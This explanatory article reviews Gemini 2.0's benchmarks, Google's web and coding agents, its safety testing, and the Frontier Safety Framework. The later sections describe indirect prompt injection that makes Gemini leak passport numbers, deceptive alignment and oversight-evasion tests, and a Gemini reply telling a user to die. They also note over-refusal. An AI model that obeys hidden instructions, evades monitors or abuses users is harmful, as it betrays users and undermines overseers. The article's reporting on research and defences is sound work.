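| SimpleQA | Factual knowledge without a search engine | 24.9% | 29.9% |
| FACTS Grounding | Keeping to a supplied document | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| MMMU | College-level questions about images | 65.9% | 71.7% |
| EgoSchema | Understanding video | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CoVoST2 | Translating speech (BLEU score) | 40.1 | 39.0 |
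| MRCR | Recall from a context of a million tokens | 82.6% | 70.5% |

The figures are for the version that Google made generally available in February 2025, so the experimental model from December may have scored differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash was ahead on ten of the 13 tests. Some of the leads are tiny, but the gains in mathematics and on questions about images are substantial, especially for a faster model.

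The clear exception is MRCR, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce the right passage from a very long conversation containing similar ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 12.1 percentage points below Gemini 1.5 Pro and slightly below Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 71.9%. The new model could accept a million tokens but was worse than its predecessors at using them. This is a weakness in a model meant for agents, since an agent's record of pages read and actions taken can grow very long.

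Google has since released several newer generations. Genie 4, for example, works with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Project Mariner

Project Mariner, the most ambitious of the agents that Google presented with Gemini 2.0, operated websites through a Chrome extension. At first, only a group of testers could use it.

The agent worked in a loop. It read the screen's pixels and page elements such as text, code, images and forms. It then made a plan based on the user's request, clicked, scrolled or typed, and read the page again. In an example on Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page, the agent finds a family recipe in the user's online files, notes which ingredients are missing, and puts them in the cart of a grocery delivery site. The December version could act only in the browser's active tab, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

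Hassabis reported that Mariner completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents, and called this the best result so far. He also said it was slow and not always accurate.

The WebVoyager benchmark (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. One task is to find an iPad cover on Apple's site and check which shop near a given postcode has it for collection. The researchers rewrote some tasks from an older collection and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, generate more in the same style. They then checked by hand that the websites contained the answers. They left out sites that required a login or a CAPTCHA.

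Scoring is difficult because prices and pages change. Only 22.3% of the tasks have an answer stable enough to list in full, so people judge from the agent's screenshots and actions whether it succeeded. To save labour, He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as the judge, and the model agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Their own agent, which could take at most 15 steps per task, succeeded on 59.1% of tasks. Google did not specify in its announcement whether people or a model had judged Mariner.

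Four months after the launch, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) showed in *An Illusion of Progress?* that WebVoyager was much easier than it looked. They wrote a simple agent that typed a query into Google Search, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, doing nothing else on the site. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. The original agent's 59.1% was therefore hardly evidence of skill at using websites, and Mariner's 83.5% must include many tasks that needed little more than a search.

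They also found that WebVoyager's automatic judging method agreed with people only 74% to 79% of the time on harder tasks, depending on the judging model. It often marked failed runs as successful because of false statements in the agent's final answer. This would matter for Mariner's score only if Google used a similar judge.

Xue and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had people judge six agents. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, succeeded on 61% of the tasks, and the open-source agent Browser Use on 30%. The reported WebVoyager scores for both were close to 90%. Part of the drop came from the researchers telling the agents not to use Google Search. They did not test Mariner, and the two drops differ too much to give a reliable correction for its score. Still, Mariner's 83.5% was very probably higher than the success rate a user would have seen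 on everyday tasks.

Even taken at face value, the score implies frequent failure on longer tasks. Suppose each task took ten independent steps and the agent had to get every one right. Each step would then succeed about 98.2% of the time (the tenth root of 0.835), and a 30-step task would succeed only about 58% of the time (0.982^30).

An agent's steps are not independent in practice, because it may notice a mistake and undo it, or misread the request at the start and get everything wrong. But the agents that Xue and colleagues tested still did worse on longer tasks. Their average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points between tasks that took a person at most five steps and tasks that took six to ten, and by another 15.4 points on longer ones.

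Google later turned Mariner into a product for adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive AI plan. This version ran on virtual machines, simulated computers in a data centre, so it no longer occupied the user's browser. It could work on up to ten tasks at once, according to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*. Users could also teach it a routine by recording their screen and explaining what they were doing.

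Google closed Mariner on 4 May 2026, without warning, according to APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). It referred users to Gemini Agent, a newer product for complex tasks. Most of Mariner's features were moving there and into the interface developers use to build on Gemini. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) attributed the closure partly to Mariner's reliance on interpreting a constant stream of screenshots, which takes a lot of computing power. The agent could also be slow or pick the wrong option. Meanwhile, interest had shifted to agents that edit files and write code directly.

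### Jules and Project Astra

Jules, the second new agent, was for programmers. It worked inside GitHub, a website where developers store code and describe bugs and requests in entries called issues. Jules took an issue, planned a change to the code and carried it out under the developer's supervision. Hassabis called it an experiment and reported no success rate. Google has since added another coding tool, Antigravity, which it describes as an "agent-first development platform".

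Google had already shown Project Astra at its developer conference in May 2024, as a prototype of a general assistant that could talk about what a phone's camera was showing. The December version, built with Gemini 2.0, could use Google Search, Maps and Lens, which identifies things in pictures. It could remember up to ten minutes of the current session, and more of the user's earlier conversations than before. It could also switch between languages and respond at about the speed of human conversation. Testers were using it on Android phones, and a small group was about to try it on prototype glasses.

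Hassabis described Astra's features but gave no measurements of how often it was right. Google planned to add Astra's abilities to other products, such as the Gemini app. In May 2026, Google still listed Project Astra among its "latest experiments".

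## How Gemini 2.0 was checked for safety and what was published

Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote in the Gemini 2.0 launch post, which Pichai introduced, that AI agents raise many safety and security questions. They called their approach "exploratory and gradual" and mentioned risk assessments and a review by an internal committee, but reported no safety test results. Google published some safety test results four months later in the model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model card is a short public document that describes a model, how its makers tested it and its known limits.

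### The checks before release

Google first ran automated tests during and after training, which measured, for example, how often the model broke the company's content policies. It then did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. Specialist teams did some of this by hand, and automated systems did more at a larger scale. According to the launch post, Gemini 2.0's reasoning had improved the automated red teaming, which could now write new tests and training data to correct the weaknesses it found. This saves a lot of labour, but tests written with the model's help may miss faults it can't detect.

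In the next step, which Google calls assurance evaluation, staff outside the development team test the model and give the developers only general findings. They keep the test questions secret because developers who knew them could end up with a model that passes the test but is no safer outside it.

Google also tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for severe risks. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, called a committee in the launch post, reviewed early assessments of the model's new abilities and advised the developers. It later reviewed the assurance results and made the final decision on the release. The model card doesn't state whether the council asked for changes, or whether it considered the framework tests.

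### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Dragan, King and Dafoe explained in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that the framework was meant to prepare for risks they considered beyond the reach of models at the time.

The framework is based on critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, the company traces how a model could cause such harm in a particular field and identifies the minimum ability it would need to play a part. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One cybersecurity level, for example, is the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations.

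Because a model might cross a threshold between two rounds of testing, the company planned "early warning evaluations" to raise an alert while the model was still some way below it. It aimed to repeat them after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. After an alert, the company would follow a response plan that included security measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, as well as filters or other safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that if these weren't ready in time, it would pause deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests.

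*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit". It also pointed out that no test result triggered a specific safeguard. The second problem mattered more, because it let the company decide what an alert required after seeing the result. Google DeepMind had itself listed linking test results to safeguards as future work.

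Google DeepMind aimed to have its Frontier Safety Framework fully implemented by early 2025, so Gemini 2.0 came out while the company was still introducing it. The launch post doesn't mention the framework. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025) reported that the company had put the framework into practice for evaluating models "such as Gemini 2.0". The model card lists framework tests among the checks before release, but doesn't specify whether that means the experimental release in December or general availability on 5 February. It also links to version 2.0 of the framework, which wasn't published until 4 February. Google evidently ran some framework tests on Gemini 2.0, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so before the public first got the model.

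Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) was stricter than the previous version. It recommended a level of security for each critical capability level, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, with the strictest level for models that could fully automate AI research. If a model reached a critical level for misuse, the company would also have to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk was acceptably low, and a governance body inside the company would have to approve it before general release.

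Version 2.0 also added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. At the first of two levels, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out such behavior. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, such monitoring no longer works, and the company did not yet have a safeguard to propose.

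In other respects the new version was looser. It replaced the testing schedule with a plan to test "regularly". In version 1.0, Google DeepMind had promised either a pause or additional protocols if safeguards fell short, but under the new version the response "may involve" a pause. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

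### Defences for agents

An agent that reads web pages or emails is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material to make the agent obey them instead of its user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their latest emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The model receives the request and the emails together as text, and can't perfectly distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read.

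Google was training the model to put the user's instructions above those of third parties. Project Mariner could also act only in the active tab and asked for confirmation before purchases, which limited the damage such an attack could do even if the model failed to resist it. These restrictions relied on the user paying attention, which became less likely once Mariner could work on ten tasks at a time.

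In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested how well the model itself could resist such injections. They wrote artificial conversations that contained private details, such as a passport number. The simulated user asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation in which the researchers had hidden an instruction. An attack counted as successful only if the model called a function that sent the correct private details to the attacker. The attacker didn't know those details in advance, so the same hidden instruction had to work across many conversations.

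The researchers used three automated methods to search for effective instructions, then tested them on 500 new examples per scenario. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no special defences, at least one method succeeded on more than 70% of examples in every scenario. Finding a highly successful instruction cost less than $10.

For Gemini 2.5, the team collected thousands of successful attacks and trained the model to carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden instruction. The table gives the share of attempts that still obtained a passport number, with averages calculated from the paper's results.

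| Scenario | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, most successful method | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, average of three methods | 80.3% | 32.9% |
| Calendar, most successful method | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, average of three methods | 98.5% | 51.4% |

Across both scenarios, the average success rate of attacks fell by 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, which still worked almost every time against the calendar function. The training had included the email function but not the calendar one, so what the model learned carried over only partly.

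When the team reused 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 to test the new model, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this easier test alone. They found a similar problem with eight added defences for Gemini 2.0. In 16 of 24 comparisons, attacks adapted to a defence did at least as well as attacks designed without it.

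Combining defences worked better. One simple measure was to follow the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information. In the calendar scenario, this cut the best attack method's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

These tests used the model without the guardrails in Google's products, and they didn't involve Mariner, so they don't measure how often attacks on real users would have succeeded. But they showed that a model like the one behind Mariner could not be trusted to ignore hidden instructions by itself, so Google was right to restrict what the agent could do.

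### The model card

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 15 April 2025. That was 125 days after the experimental release and 69 days after general availability.

The card compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro on automated safety tests. Policy violations fell by 1.0 percentage point in both the text test and the multilingual test, but rose by 1.5 points when the model wrote about images. The tone of its refusals improved by 1.5 points, and its ability to follow instructions safely was unchanged.

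The model card gives only the changes in violation rates, not the rates themselves. A fall of one percentage point would halve a rate of 2% but barely affect a rate of 20%. Google says the rate for images is low despite the increase, but gives no figure. It names unnecessary refusals and a sometimes "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations. The model might, for example, refuse to answer the harmless question "Do I sound Italian?"

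The more serious omission is that Google reports no results from its Frontier Safety Framework tests, not even whether Gemini 2.0 Flash triggered an alert, although it lists the tests among its checks. It promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page still dated the card's latest version 15 April 2025.

### The charge of broken promises

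The public dispute over late safety reports concerned the next model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in late March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025) argued in the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had apparently broken promises to the US government and at international summits. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where Google could responsibly disclose them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had promised to be publicly transparent about how it evaluated safety, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

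A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before release and that documents were "forthcoming". A six-page model card followed about three weeks after release. Google then called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report when the model's final version came out, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or was withholding the results until general release.

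Google's reply addresses whether it tested the model, but the promises also covered publishing. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote contain no deadline, so a late report doesn't clearly break the wording of the promises. But it defeats much of their purpose, because people were using the model before outsiders could examine the evidence.

Google's delay in publishing a model card is in one way harder to defend for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company could describe as a preview. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been generally available for more than two months before its card appeared, and even the experimental version was open to all Gemini users from the first day. However, the White House promise applied less clearly to Gemini 2.0 Flash, because it was a fast, mid-sized release and not obviously ahead of the best models of the time.

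### What Google DeepMind publishes now

The company's reporting had improved considerably by November 2025, when it published a separate document on framework tests for a new flagship model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a result for every risk area and concludes that the model reached no critical capability level, though it did reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It also solved three of 11 tests of situational awareness and one of four tests of stealth, both relevant to whether a model could undermine human control.

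Outside specialists tested a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind says their findings agreed with its own. Google DeepMind also discloses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the cybersecurity alert threshold. The Gemini 2.0 Flash model card lacks this kind of information.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, sets out the current rules. It adds tracked capability levels for significant risks that fall short of severe harm. It also requires a capability assessment before a new frontier model is first deployed externally, except for low-risk deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers. A release to all Gemini users, like the one in December 2024, would be unlikely to qualify for that exception.

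Outsiders still depend largely on the company's own judgment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, considers version 3.1 an improvement but finds its governance section thin. That section names no councils, whereas version 2.0 named three that could review response plans, including the Responsibility and Safety Council. Some newer model cards are also hard to read on their own. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, refers readers to the previous model's card for acceptable uses and further limitations.

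### A threatening reply and outside grades

In November 2024, a month before Gemini 2.0 came out, an earlier version of Gemini sent a threatening message to Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan. Reddy had asked for homework help on the challenges facing older adults. The chatbot called him a burden on society and told him to die, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Google said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this one had broken its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Reddy and his sister objected that such a message could endanger someone who was alone and already considering self-harm.

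Some people online suspected that a user had manipulated the chatbot, which Reddy denied. Google didn't answer questions about whether that was possible. The message shows that Gemini's safety filters could fail badly in an ordinary conversation, though not how often it produced such replies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), a broader outside assessment, appeared on 11 December 2024, the day Google launched Gemini 2.0. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, graded six companies on 42 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic came first with a C, and the other five, including Google DeepMind, got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI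 Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

The grade covered the company's practices in general, not the new model. It depended partly on what the company disclosed, so good work that Google DeepMind kept private would have earned little credit. A year later the company received a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025). That edition had 35 indicators instead of 42, so better practices may not fully explain the higher grade.

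Google DeepMind received another C in July 2026. The reviewers also said that it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The softer wording on pauses in version 2.0 of its framework supports this criticism of Google DeepMind. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches a critical level for misuse can't go to outside users until a body within the company finds the remaining risk acceptable. But that body may judge the model more favourably if a competitor already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.
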